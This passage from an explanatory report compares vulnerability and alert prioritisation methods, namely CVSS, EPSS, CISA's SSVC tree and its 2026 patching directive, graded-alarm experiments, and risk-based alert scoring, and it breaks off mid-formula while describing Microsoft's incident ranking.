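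Most of Wunder's participants knew that scores varied between raters, and most still found CVSS useful. They valued having a common way to tell customers and colleagues how serious a flaw is. AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, builds on CVSS partly because security teams already know it.

### Severity is not risk

The CVSS base score measures severity, and FIRST says nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Critics often complain that CVSS is a poor guide to what to patch, and FIRST replies that the base score was never meant for that. The base score describes a reasonable worst case across all the places where a product might run. Whoever runs the product is supposed to add threat information and details of their own systems. FIRST calls the base score CVSS-B and the score with both additions CVSS-BTE.

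Those additions can change the score greatly. In the CVSS SIG's guide, the network device's score falls from 9.3 to 7.7 behind a firewall and an intrusion prevention system, and to 0.1 with a full set of protections and no known exploit. The default is to assume that attackers are already using a working exploit, although, according to the guide, only 3–5% of published flaws have known exploits.

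In practice, many organisations never use the optional scores. Only 55% of Wunder's participants used them at work, while 59% used CVSS to decide what to fix first. Public databases mostly supply only the base score. FIRST's reply fairly answers the charge that CVSS doesn't predict attacks, but it doesn't address the other two problems, the arbitrary weights and the disagreement between raters.

### What EPSS predicts

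EPSS estimates the probability that someone will observe at least one attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The attempt could be against any system in the world, as the US health agency CMS points out, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that a particular company has a 20% chance of being attacked. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* also warns that EPSS doesn't account for a company's defences or the harm an attack would do.

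The first version of EPSS, built to run in a spreadsheet, had 16 input variables and predicted exploitation within a year of a flaw's publication. The second switched to machine learning and shortened the window to 30 days, because most organisations decide what to patch about once a month. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which had 1,477 inputs. These included the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, the CVSS answers, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone had published code to exploit it. Four organisations supplied training records from sensors that detect attempted attacks. Between July 2016 and the end of 2022, these sensors recorded attempts against 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published.

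Anyone can download new EPSS scores every day. According to FIRST, a recorded attack doesn't directly raise a flaw's score, because the model uses attack records only in training. When the developers tried using recent attack records as an input, the model gave very low scores to every flaw that had none, even though the sensors may have missed attacks on those flaws. FIRST therefore advises teams to use evidence of exploitation when they have it and EPSS when they don't.

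The current version of EPSS is version 5, which covers more than 318,000 flaws. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that generates the scores, set its release for 15 June 2026. Version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. Jacobs and colleagues reported 0.779 for version 3, but on older data, so the higher figure doesn't mean the model has got worse since.

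Empirical Security reports improving both the ranking and the calibration, but gives a number only for the ranking. It checks calibration by comparing the scores of all flaws with how often attackers exploited them, as its *Probability and Prediction* describes. CVSS scores can't be tested this way, because no event could prove a severity of 9.3 wrong.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring systems on Microsoft's monthly patches. It criticised EPSS because fewer than 20% of known exploited flaws had ever scored above 50% before the US government listed them as exploited. This limits EPSS as a source of confident warnings, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong. If EPSS correctly gives 100,000 flaws a 1% chance of exploitation each, attackers will exploit about 1,000 of them, even though none scored above 1%.

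CERT/CC has also argued that because outsiders can't inspect the data behind EPSS, its makers need to be especially clear about which event the probability refers to. The sensors that supply the data mostly recognise attacks by known signatures. If attackers exploit a flaw in ways the sensors can't detect, the flaw counts as unexploited in both the training and test data.

### Percentiles instead of labels

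Most EPSS scores are close to zero. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, plotted over 170,000 of them in March 2022 and found the vast majority below 10%. A flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation was at about the 88th percentile of all published flaws.

Readers might ignore a flaw reported as "10%" but patch it right away if the same flaw were reported as "88th percentile". Romanosky and Jacobs recommend giving both, as in "15.3% (92nd)", with the probability as the main score. The percentile depends on which flaws are compared, so it would change if a company ranked only the flaws on its own network, but the probability would stay the same.

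Probabilities can also be combined. If a laptop has 100 unpatched flaws, each with an independent 1% chance of exploitation, the probability that attackers will try at least one of them somewhere is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. CVSS scores and "low" labels can't be combined this way.

Risk Based Prioritization's *What Users Ask For* reports that people who are used to CVSS still ask for labels. Romanosky and Jacobs acknowledge that labels save mental effort, but EPSS doesn't publish any. Their reasons are that no cutoff is right for everyone, and that a boundary at 0.5 would separate flaws scored 0.499 and 0.501 as sharply as flaws scored 0.001 and 0.999. Users who want labels therefore have to choose their own cutoffs. Empirical Security suggests several ways to set them for its own commercial model, such as working through the top 10–15% each cycle or giving each tier a deadline, but cautions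 that attackers may exploit flaws below any threshold.

The receiver also has to revisit its cutoffs when the model changes. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's EPSS score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, the planned release date for EPSS version 5. The new model is the most likely cause. A team with a threshold of 0.5% would have had to patch this flaw, even though attackers may not have done anything new.

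### Patching by severity or by probability

A common policy is to patch everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compared this policy with an EPSS threshold chosen to catch about the same share of exploited flaws. The comparison used roughly 239,000 published flaws and the attacks recorded over the following 30 days. The first row of the table also shows what a random choice of the same number of flaws would achieve.

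| Policy | Share of all flaws patched | Share of exploited flaws patched | Share of patches that fix an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.7% | 50.7% | about 4% |
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS threshold | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

The CVSS policy requires patching half of all flaws, yet it catches only about one and a half times as many exploited flaws as patching the same number at random would. The EPSS policy gets a similar result from about 14,000 patches instead of 121,000. Jacobs and colleagues found much the same with version 3 of EPSS. To catch about 82% of exploited flaws, a team would patch 7.3% of all flaws with an EPSS threshold of 0.088, or 58.1% with a CVSS threshold. The paper also cites earlier studies, including two by Allodi and Massacci, which found that CVSS does a poor job of ranking exploited flaws above others.

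EPSS's developers made both comparisons, and they tested CVSS on predicting exploitation, which it isn't meant to predict. They also counted every exploited flaw equally, regardless of how much harm it caused. The results are good evidence that a team shouldn't use severity as a stand-in for likelihood, but they don't support ignoring severity.

Multiplying the two scores can rank flaws in the wrong order, because a CVSS score doesn't measure loss. Suppose the network device flaw, with a CVSS score of 9.8, has a 5% chance of exploitation, and a cross-site scripting flaw scored 5.4 has a 10% chance. The products are 0.49 and 0.54, so the scripting flaw would rank first. But if the company would lose 100 from an attack on the device and 5 from one on the website, the expected losses are 5 and 0.5, assuming for simplicity that the probabilities apply to the company's own systems. A company that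 wants to combine likelihood with severity needs its own estimate of what it would lose in each attack. The CVSS ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability help more with that estimate than the overall score does.

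## SSVC and the 2026 US patching directive: action categories in place of scores

A company that knows a flaw's CVSS score and EPSS probability, and has estimated its own losses, still has to decide how soon to patch. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CERT/CC developed as an alternative to CVSS, produces that decision directly. An analyst answers a few questions about the flaw, and a decision tree assigns an action category to each combination of answers. In June 2026 the US government adopted such a tree to set patching deadlines for its civilian agencies.

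### The argument against scores

Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, argue that organisations need to choose between actions, and that "decisions are not numbers". They accept that a number is sometimes enough to decide, as when a child with a temperature of 105°F is taken straight to hospital. But CVSS's designers accepted errors of up to 0.5 points, and the critical band starts at 9.0. Spring and colleagues therefore estimate that a flaw scored 8.9 is about 60% high and 40% critical. If a company patches critical flaws sooner than high ones, this flaw's deadline depends partly on chance.

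They also argue that numbers are more useful when there are data to support them and people agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management doesn't yet meet either condition. SSVC therefore uses only ordered answers. Active exploitation ranks above published exploit code, but, as CERT/CC points out, it makes no sense to subtract one from the other. Different groups can have different decision trees, because a company that makes software faces different choices from one that installs it. A reader can trace how the answers led to the action.

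This is a strong argument against CVSS, whose weights don't come from measured harm, but a weaker one against EPSS, whose makers can check its predictions against recorded attacks. Categories also don't remove the uncertainty that makes an 8.9 ambiguous. An analyst who is 60% sure that attackers could automate an attack still has to answer yes or no, and the resulting action looks as firm as if the answer had been obvious.

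CERT/CC concedes that people find false precision comforting, so the lack of scores may put some off SSVC. Organisations that need numbers could relabel the four outcomes 1 to 4, but CERT/CC warns that people may then wrongly treat the labels as quantities. For example, a dashboard might average a 1 and a 4 to get 2.5, which doesn't correspond to any action.

### One flaw in CISA's tree

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian government networks, has its own version of SSVC. The guide that CISA (2022) published has four questions:

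- **Exploitation:** is there no sign of it, a public proof of concept showing how to do it, or evidence of active attacks?
- **Automatable:** can attackers reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker get partial or total control of the software?
- **Mission and well-being:** is the potential harm to essential functions and to people low, medium or high?

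The answer to the last question is high if the software directly provides an essential function or if a compromise would do irreversible harm, low if both kinds of harm are minimal, and medium otherwise. The guide says the combined result shows whether exploitation is likely, although both parts of it concern consequences.

There are four outcomes. "Track" means patching on the normal schedule and taking no other action for now. "Track\*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and patching sooner than normal. "Act" means also involving the organisation's leaders and patching as soon as possible. Of the 36 possible combinations of answers, 18 lead to Track, 4 to Track\*, 10 to Attend and 4 to Act.

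The network device flaw described earlier lets anyone on the internet gain full control without a login. Suppose researchers have published exploit code, but nobody has reported an attack. The guide suggests answering yes to "automatable" for flaws that let attackers run code without logging in. Technical impact is total. Mission and well-being is medium if the device supports essential functions at several agencies but doesn't directly provide any, and a compromise would do little harm to the public. The outcome is then Track\*, so the agencies can patch on their normal schedule.

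| Change to one answer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No change | Track\* |
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | Act |
| No public exploit code exists | Track |
| Attackers can't automate the attack | Track\* |
| Attackers get only partial control | Track |
| Mission and well-being is low | Track |
| Mission and well-being is high | Attend |

A credible report of attacks moves the flaw two levels, from Track\* to Act. Its CVSS base score would stay the same.

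The tree is in effect a risk matrix with four axes, so very different risks can share a category. This matters less than it did for the risk matrix, because two flaws in Track only have to deserve the same response, even if one is riskier. But CISA chose which responses go with which answers, so an organisation with different costs would need to redraw the tree. CISA also leaves out "unknown" as an answer and tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption instead, so a reader can't tell from the outcome how confident the analyst was.

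### Deadlines in the 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which federal civilian agencies must follow. CISA (2026) said it harmonises and improves two earlier directives, BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01. BOD 19-02 covered systems reachable from the internet. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) explains that deadlines under such rules often depended on the CVSS band, with 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high ones. BOD 22-01 established the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2021 and required agencies to fix every flaw in it, typically within 14 days, whatever its CVSS score.

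The new directive combines evidence of exploitation with three other variables. Two come from SSVC: whether attackers can automate the attack and whether they gain partial or total control. The third is whether the public can reach the vulnerable machine. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* and InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* contain the same table, which gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations. In the version below, "triage" means a forensic check for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

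| Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Attacker's control | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and triage |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
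| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

For flaws in the catalog, the deadline is 14 days if at most one of the other three risk factors applies and three days if two or more do. Agencies with a three-day deadline must also perform triage if the flaw would give an attacker total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* shows that a flaw outside the catalog can also get a three-day deadline if all three other factors apply.

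The network device flaw is one of these. On an exposed device it has a three-day deadline even though nobody has reported an attack, whereas the 2022 tree let the agencies patch on their normal schedule. One reason is that the agency's mission isn't a factor in the directive. If the public can't reach the device, the deadline is 60 days, but it drops to three days, with triage, as soon as CISA adds the flaw to the catalog.

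Agencies can also lengthen a deadline by changing their own systems. If a flaw in the catalog gives attackers total control but they can't automate the attack, the deadline is three days on an exposed server. Taking the server off the internet extends it to 14 days. A severity score for the flaw alone couldn't reflect that change.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites attackers' use of AI as a reason to act quickly, since it "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. The directive also lets agencies defer fixing low-risk flaws, which leaves more time for the urgent ones.

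Triage is included because a patch fixes a flaw but doesn't remove attackers who have already exploited it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the recommended steps. Within two hours of CISA adding a flaw to the catalog, an agency should determine whether triage applies. Within a day, it should save evidence that would be lost when a machine loses power, and only then apply the patch. It should start analysing the evidence on the second day and produce a report by the end of the third. The action category specifies both a faster deadline and a different kind of work, which a higher score couldn't do without a separate rule.

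### Missing answers and early practice

CISA says it publishes answers to the three questions about the flaw itself for every vulnerability with a public identifier. But *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* (Garrity, June 2026) put the coverage at only 45.8%, which would leave agencies to work out the rest themselves. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells those answers, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap.

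The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers are exploiting before CISA has added them to the catalog. The second gap comes from treating exploitation as a yes-or-no question. Two flaws outside the catalog that are otherwise alike get the same deadline, even if EPSS gives one a 90% chance of exploitation and the other 0.1%.

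Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines, so it is too early to judge compliance. BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the directive didn't penalise those that missed its deadlines. Data from organisations in general suggest that the three-day deadline will be hard to meet. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws detected on their systems (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*), down from 38% the year before, according to Tenable.

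CISA has already been setting short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that flaws in PHP, a language many websites use, could let attackers control government servers without a password. The following week, agencies had until 10 November to patch a flaw in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (Rojas, 2026) used "high-severity" in its headline and "critical" in its summary. A team with a separate rule for each severity band would have had to find out which label was right, but the deadline was the same either way.

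### How the systems rated the same flaws

Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, CISA's 2022 tree and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly patches from April to July 2024. The Exploitability Index is an academic score that combines a neural network's analysis of a flaw's description with the product's history of exploited flaws. For CISA's tree, a security team answered the questions and worked out each flaw's outcome at low, medium and high mission impact.

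The researchers sorted the results into bins and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. They concluded that a flaw's apparent urgency depends heavily on which system a team uses.

But the near-zero figures partly reflect how the researchers sorted the scores. Most EPSS scores are close to zero, so almost all fall in the lowest of ten equal bins, while CVSS scores cluster near the top. If EPSS had put every flaw in its lowest bin, kappa would have been exactly zero, even if the two systems had ranked the flaws in the same order. When the researchers compared rankings instead, CVSS had a weak to moderate correlation with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index. Some disagreement is also expected because CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures likelihood.

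The comparison is more useful for showing how much work each system creates. The researchers counted the flaws in each system's top three non-empty bins. EPSS had four flaws in those bins. The tree with medium mission impact had 8 in its top level, 13 in its top two and 37 in its top three. The paper doesn't label these as running totals, but they must be, because with medium impact only flaws under active attack can reach Act or Attend, and there were 13 of those. That puts 8 flaws in Act, 5 in Attend and 24 in Track\*.

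CVSS, the Exploitability Index and the tree with low or high mission impact each placed more than half of all the flaws in their top three bins. For the tree with low impact, this is a result of the counting method. Its only possible outcomes are Attend and Track, so the top three bins include even the flaws that need no action. CVSS, however, does prioritise poorly, because so many flaws had tied scores that a list of the top 20 would have contained 198. For the tree with high mission impact, the list would have contained 279. An organisation that rates everything it runs as essential therefore gets little help from the tree in deciding what to patch first.

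The 13 flaws under active attack don't show which system is best. CVSS scored 12 of them at 7.0 or higher, but it also scored more than half of all 600 flaws that high. The tree often rated the 13 highly, but the security team had used the KEV catalog to answer the tree's question about exploitation, so those ratings were not predictions. EPSS scored nine of the 13 below 10% and one above 70%, and had no score for the other three.

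### Whether EPSS should have exceeded 50%

Koscinski and colleagues also looked up the EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalog, using one score a month. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9% of the flaws had ever reached a score of 50%, and 8.3% had reached 90%.

Low figures like these can occur even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 flaws a 60% chance of exploitation and 12,000 flaws a 2% chance. Attackers exploit 60 flaws from the first group and 240 from the second. Only 60 of the 300 exploited flaws, or 20%, had scores above 50%, which is almost exactly the share the researchers found for EPSS.

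A test of calibration would also have to include the flaws that attackers never exploited. Looking only at exploited flaws shows how many of them a team would have caught by waiting for a score of 50%. The team would have caught about one in five, so 50% is a poor threshold for most teams.

A more serious limitation is that 22.4% of the flaws in the study had no EPSS score before CISA listed them. A lower threshold can't help with those, so a team needs evidence of exploitation from another source. This is one reason to combine EPSS with the KEV catalog.

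### Scores inside a tree

Shimizu and Hashimoto's method, Vulnerability Management Chaining, uses a two-stage decision tree. A flaw passes the first stage if it is in the KEV catalog or its EPSS score is at least 0.088, and the second if its CVSS score is at least 7.0. Flaws that pass both stages need urgent patching. Unlike SSVC, the method uses only published data, so nobody has to answer questions about each flaw.

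Shimizu and Hashimoto tested the method on 28,377 flaws published over 13 months, using network intrusion records and security companies' reports to identify the exploited ones. It cut the number of flaws needing urgent work from about 16,000 under a CVSS policy to about 850, and still caught about 86% of exploited flaws, compared with 90–100% for CVSS. Using both first-stage sources also caught 57 more exploited flaws. Shimizu and Hashimoto say that neither source captures these individually, but a flaw has to be in at least one source to pass the first stage, so these are presumably flaws that a team relying on only one source would have missed.

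Most of the saving comes from checking for likely exploitation before severity. The CVSS stage is harder to justify, because it can remove a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A stored cross-site scripting flaw scored 5.4 would fail this stage even if it were in the KEV catalog. Analysts often give the same flaw different CVSS scores, so whether it reaches 7.0 can depend on who scored it.

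Fixed cutoffs can also put flaws in the wrong order, as the risk matrix did. Suppose the network device flaw, scored 9.8, isn't in the catalog, has a 5% chance of exploitation, and would cost the company 100 if exploited. Another flaw, scored 7.2, has a 10% chance of exploitation and would cost 20. The tree marks only the second as urgent, but if the EPSS probabilities applied to the company's own systems, the first would have the larger expected loss, 5 compared with 2.

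The 0.088 threshold comes from the research on EPSS version 3 described earlier, and version 5 may give quite different results at the same threshold. The right threshold also depends on costs. By Elkan's rule, 0.088 is right for a company that loses about ten times as much from leaving an exploited flaw open as from patching one unnecessarily. If an attack on the network device would cost 50 times as much as an unnecessary patch, its threshold should be about 0.02, and the flaw with a 5% chance of exploitation would count as urgent.

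## Security alerts: fatigue, graded alarms and accumulated risk scores

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's computers for attacks in progress. They have to work faster than a team that patches flaws, which has days to work through its list. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) reports that large centres expect to assess an incident within five to ten minutes. Tools on laptops, servers and networks send alerts to a central system, usually with a severity label. First-line analysts decide which alerts to investigate, a second line investigates them, and a third looks for attackers that the tools missed.

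### Alert fatigue

When most alerts are false, analysts begin to treat all of them less carefully, a problem called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines it with three measurements: the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious, the share of alerts that nobody reaches a decision on, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of their shift. A security operations centre has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds what it can tolerate.

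Tired analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming the queue by severity and relying too heavily on the tools' own severity ratings. These habits give skilled attackers blind spots to exploit. Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, adds that analysts often disable detection rules or pass alerts to colleagues. Severity tiers are therefore partly a way to cope with fatigue, and analysts are more likely to miss an attack that sets off only low-severity alerts.

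There are few good measurements of how many alerts are false. Ndichu and colleagues cite one from a single large operations centre, where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. That fits Axelsson's base-rate argument. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded alerts from 44 servers at a working software company. Six detection rules produced 15,060 alerts in just under six days. An attack staged by the researchers accounted for 1,866 of them, which leaves about 2,300 false alerts a day from one tool.

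Other widely repeated figures have weaker support. Moran repeats second-hand estimates that a typical company gets at least 10,000 alerts a day, more than half of them false, and that false alarms overwhelm 64% of security teams. A 2022 study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic has "99% false positives" in its title, but it is a qualitative study of analysts' views, not a count of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues graded the evidence in 87 studies of AI tools for screening alerts, separating peer-reviewed tests with working analysts from vendors' own production data and from benchmarks. Only a few studies had any evidence from real operations.

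*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports laboratory experiments that varied the share of alarms that were real. When half were real, 8% of participants acted on nearly every alarm, and when 90% were real, 90% of participants did. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) summarises these results and adds that ignoring nearly every alarm became much more common once fewer than 40% were real. At intermediate levels, most people acted on about the same share of alarms as were real, so they acted on roughly half if half were real. Security analysts are trained and can usually investigate an alert before acting, but if only one alert in 10,000 is real, that share is far below the 40% at which many more participants began to ignore nearly every alarm.

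### Graded alarms in the laboratory

One proposed remedy is an alarm that shows how likely it is to be right. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a four-level alarm, which divided both the alarm state and the quiet state into a more and a less certain level. Participants responded to alarms while doing a tracking task. The likelihood levels did not affect their tracking, but improved their decisions about the alarms when the tracking was difficult. The experiment had only four participants, so it was closer to a pilot study.

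Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, with 60 people playing the operator of a chemical plant. Participants worked out how much of each chemical to order while an automatic system checked a container of finished product every eight seconds. About 30 of the 100 containers were faulty. The system raised 68 alerts, 29 of them correct. Some participants saw a red alarm for every alert, while others saw red for the 16 most likely faults, 14 of which were real, and amber for the other 52. Participants earned 1.5 points for a correct order and lost 2 for repairing a good container or missing a faulty one.

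Participants with the two-state alarm acted on about two-thirds of the alerts. Those with the three-level alarm acted on 99% of red alarms but only 31% of warnings, and made fewer mistakes. They ignored more alerts in total, but the ones they ignored were more likely to be false.

Half the participants could also open a picture of the container's data to check whether an alert was right. Those with the two-state alarm checked 92% of alerts. Those with three levels checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. Both groups now made about the same number of mistakes, but those with three levels completed more orders, presumably because they spent less time checking. This version is closer to an analyst's job, and it suggests that grading alerts would mainly save analysts time. However, a real investigation takes far longer than opening a picture, and may not show whether the alert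 was right.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then compared alarms with two, three and four levels, this time testing 44 students who couldn't check the alerts.

| Alarm | Level | Times shown | Share correct | Times students acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-level | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
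| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-level | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Higher warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Lower warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest mistakes with four levels and the most with two. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed didn't change significantly, and in security, missed attacks usually do more harm than false alarms.

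The students with four levels seemed to treat them as two, acting on most higher warnings and almost no lower ones. Zirk and colleagues therefore tried a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold, set at the boundary between the higher and lower warnings. It was right 69% of the time, and every participant acted on every alarm and ignored everything else. They missed fewer faulty containers than the users of any other alarm, even though the strict alarm missed more than the other alarms did. The four-level alarm also did better than the lenient two-state alarm at separating good containers from faulty ones, but the three-level alarm's advantage wasn't statistically significant this time.

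The payoffs help to explain these results. Both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, so Elkan's rule is to act when the chance of a fault is above 0.5. Only 43% of the lenient alarm's alerts are correct, so the best policy is to ignore it, which leads to about 30 mistakes per 100 containers, compared with 40 for obeying every alert. With the three-level alarm, the best policy is to act only on red, which leads to about 18 mistakes. The best policies for the four-level alarm and the strict two-state alarm also lead to about 18 mistakes. Levels beyond three therefore added no useful information for this task, but they made it easier for people to find the best policy, and the strict alarm made it easier still.

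The same warning levels could be useless if the costs were different. If a missed fault cost ten times as much as a needless repair, anything with more than a 9% chance of being faulty would be worth repairing. Even the lower warnings mean a chance above 9%, so the operator should make the repair after every alert, whatever its level.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found no overall benefit from a third alert level. In their first experiment, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. An alert that was right 75% of the time helped them. The three-level alert added a "maybe" signal for aircraft due to pass about three or four miles away, close to the limit for a conflict. Pilots responded faster with three levels when the joystick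 task was easy, but more slowly when it was hard. Sorkin and colleagues, by contrast, had found a benefit specifically under a heavy workload. Wiczorek and Manzey questioned whether levels based on distance count as likelihood levels.

Most of these participants were students who practised for minutes rather than years. In the chemical-plant experiments, 30% of containers were faulty, a far higher base rate than any operations centre faces. The alarm levels also showed likelihood, so the results may not carry over to security labels that show severity.

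### Adding up weak signals

Risk-based alerting, which the software company Splunk and its users have popularised since 2018, is meant to reduce the number of alerts that analysts see. Uetz and colleagues describe the method in four steps.

1. A central system collects the events from every detection tool and gives each one points, for example according to its severity label.
2. The system adjusts the points for the importance of the user or machine. An event on a server that controls everyone's logins would get more than the same event on an ordinary laptop.
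3. It links the points to that user or machine over a period such as a day.
4. It raises one alert for an analyst if the total passes a threshold, or if the events match a pattern, such as three different detection rules triggering within a day.

Suppose a system adds up the points for each machine's events, with 20 for a low event and 40 for a medium one, and alerts an analyst when the total passes 50. On one laptop, a PDF reader crashes, a new user account appears, and that evening the machine sends an unusual amount of data to an outside address. Each event is low, but they total 60 points, so the analyst gets an alert. A server with one medium event has 40 points and triggers no alert. A queue sorted by severity would put the server first and leave the laptop's three events among the other low ones. Severity labels alone don't specify how many low events outweigh a medium one.

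Adding points is statistically sound if the points measure evidence. Suppose a low event is 5 times as common on compromised machines as on clean ones, and a medium event 25 times. If events of different kinds occur independently within each group, these ratios multiply. When one machine in 1,000 is compromised, the odds of compromise are 125 to 999 for the laptop, a probability of about 11%, and 25 to 999 for the server, about 2.4%. On this scale, every 20 points multiplies the odds by five.

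In practice, the points usually come from severity labels and expert judgement, so 60 points doesn't correspond to any known probability. The events often aren't independent either. If a faulty backup job triggers the same low-severity rule three times, it also gets 60 points, even though the second and third events add almost no evidence.

At Splunk's conferences, one company reported that the share of its alerts that were real rose from about 7% to 33%, and another reported cutting its number of alerts by 80%. Uetz and colleagues treat these reports as anecdotal and set out to test the method systematically.

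### Five ways to rank alerts

Uetz and colleagues gave each alert a score instead of choosing a threshold, and assumed analysts would read down the list until they ran out of time. They took three ideas from existing risk-based rules and added two of their own. They then measured each idea with AUROC, here the probability that a real alert ranks above a false one, on eight sets of alerts from one company and four simulated networks.

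| What raises an alert's score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| A high severity level | 0.72 |
| Many alerts on the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| Many different kinds of alert on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| A kind of alert that is rare that day | 0.48 |
| A kind of alert that doesn't recur on a regular schedule | 0.57 |
| Weighted mix of all five | 0.92 |

To avoid overstating the mix's performance, the researchers tested it on each dataset with weights averaged from the other seven. Variety had the largest average weight, at 44%, and severity had 12%. Variety is probably useful because a misconfigured program tends to trigger one rule repeatedly, while an attacker who breaks in, looks around and copies files triggers several.

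Severity levels ranked alerts significantly better than chance overall, so discarding them would lose information. But their usefulness varied widely. They separated real from false alerts almost perfectly in two datasets and did no better than chance, or barely better, in three others, including the one from the real company. A team can't know whether its own severity labels are useful for ranking until it tests them.

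The difference is clearest when an analyst has time to check only a tenth of the alerts. In the dataset where real alerts were rarest, 44 of the 9,186 alerts were real. The mix ranked 43 of them in the top tenth, while severity ranked about 29 there on average. In another dataset, with 51 real alerts among 1,819, the mix ranked 50 in the top tenth and severity about 8. These counts may exaggerate the practical difference, because all the real alerts in a dataset came from a single staged attack, and an analyst who recognises one of them might discover the whole attack.

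The mix also depends on later alerts, because its variety rule uses alerts from half an hour before and after the one it is scoring. The score therefore isn't final for half an hour. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. They call this drop manageable, which may be true for an analyst reviewing the morning's queue. But a detector that has to decide whether to let an AI assistant send an email can't wait for later alerts, and on these figures it would lose most of the mix's advantage over severity alone.

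The scores aren't calibrated either. Uetz and colleagues scaled each rule's scores to average about 0.5 whatever the base rate, but calibrated scores would average about 0.005 on the dataset with 44 real alerts.

The evaluation assumes that every alert takes the same time to review and that analysts follow the ranking, but analysts might distrust the ranking and check the low-ranked alerts anyway. Nobody tested the method with analysts, and only the company's dataset contained real users' activity. Attackers who know the method could also leave long gaps between their steps so that the events never add up to a high score, though Uetz and colleagues point out that a single step often triggers several rules.

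### Ranking incidents at Microsoft

Freitas and colleagues at Microsoft describe a ranking system that tens of thousands of organisations use as part of Microsoft Defender. It ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, by how urgently they need investigation, but doesn't determine whether they are real.

The system breaks each incident into components, such as the detector that raised an alert, its severity label, the attack technique and whether an important machine is involved. It adds up a value for each component, which is its rarity multiplied by its frequency:

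rarity = log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

frequency = 3f / (f + 2)

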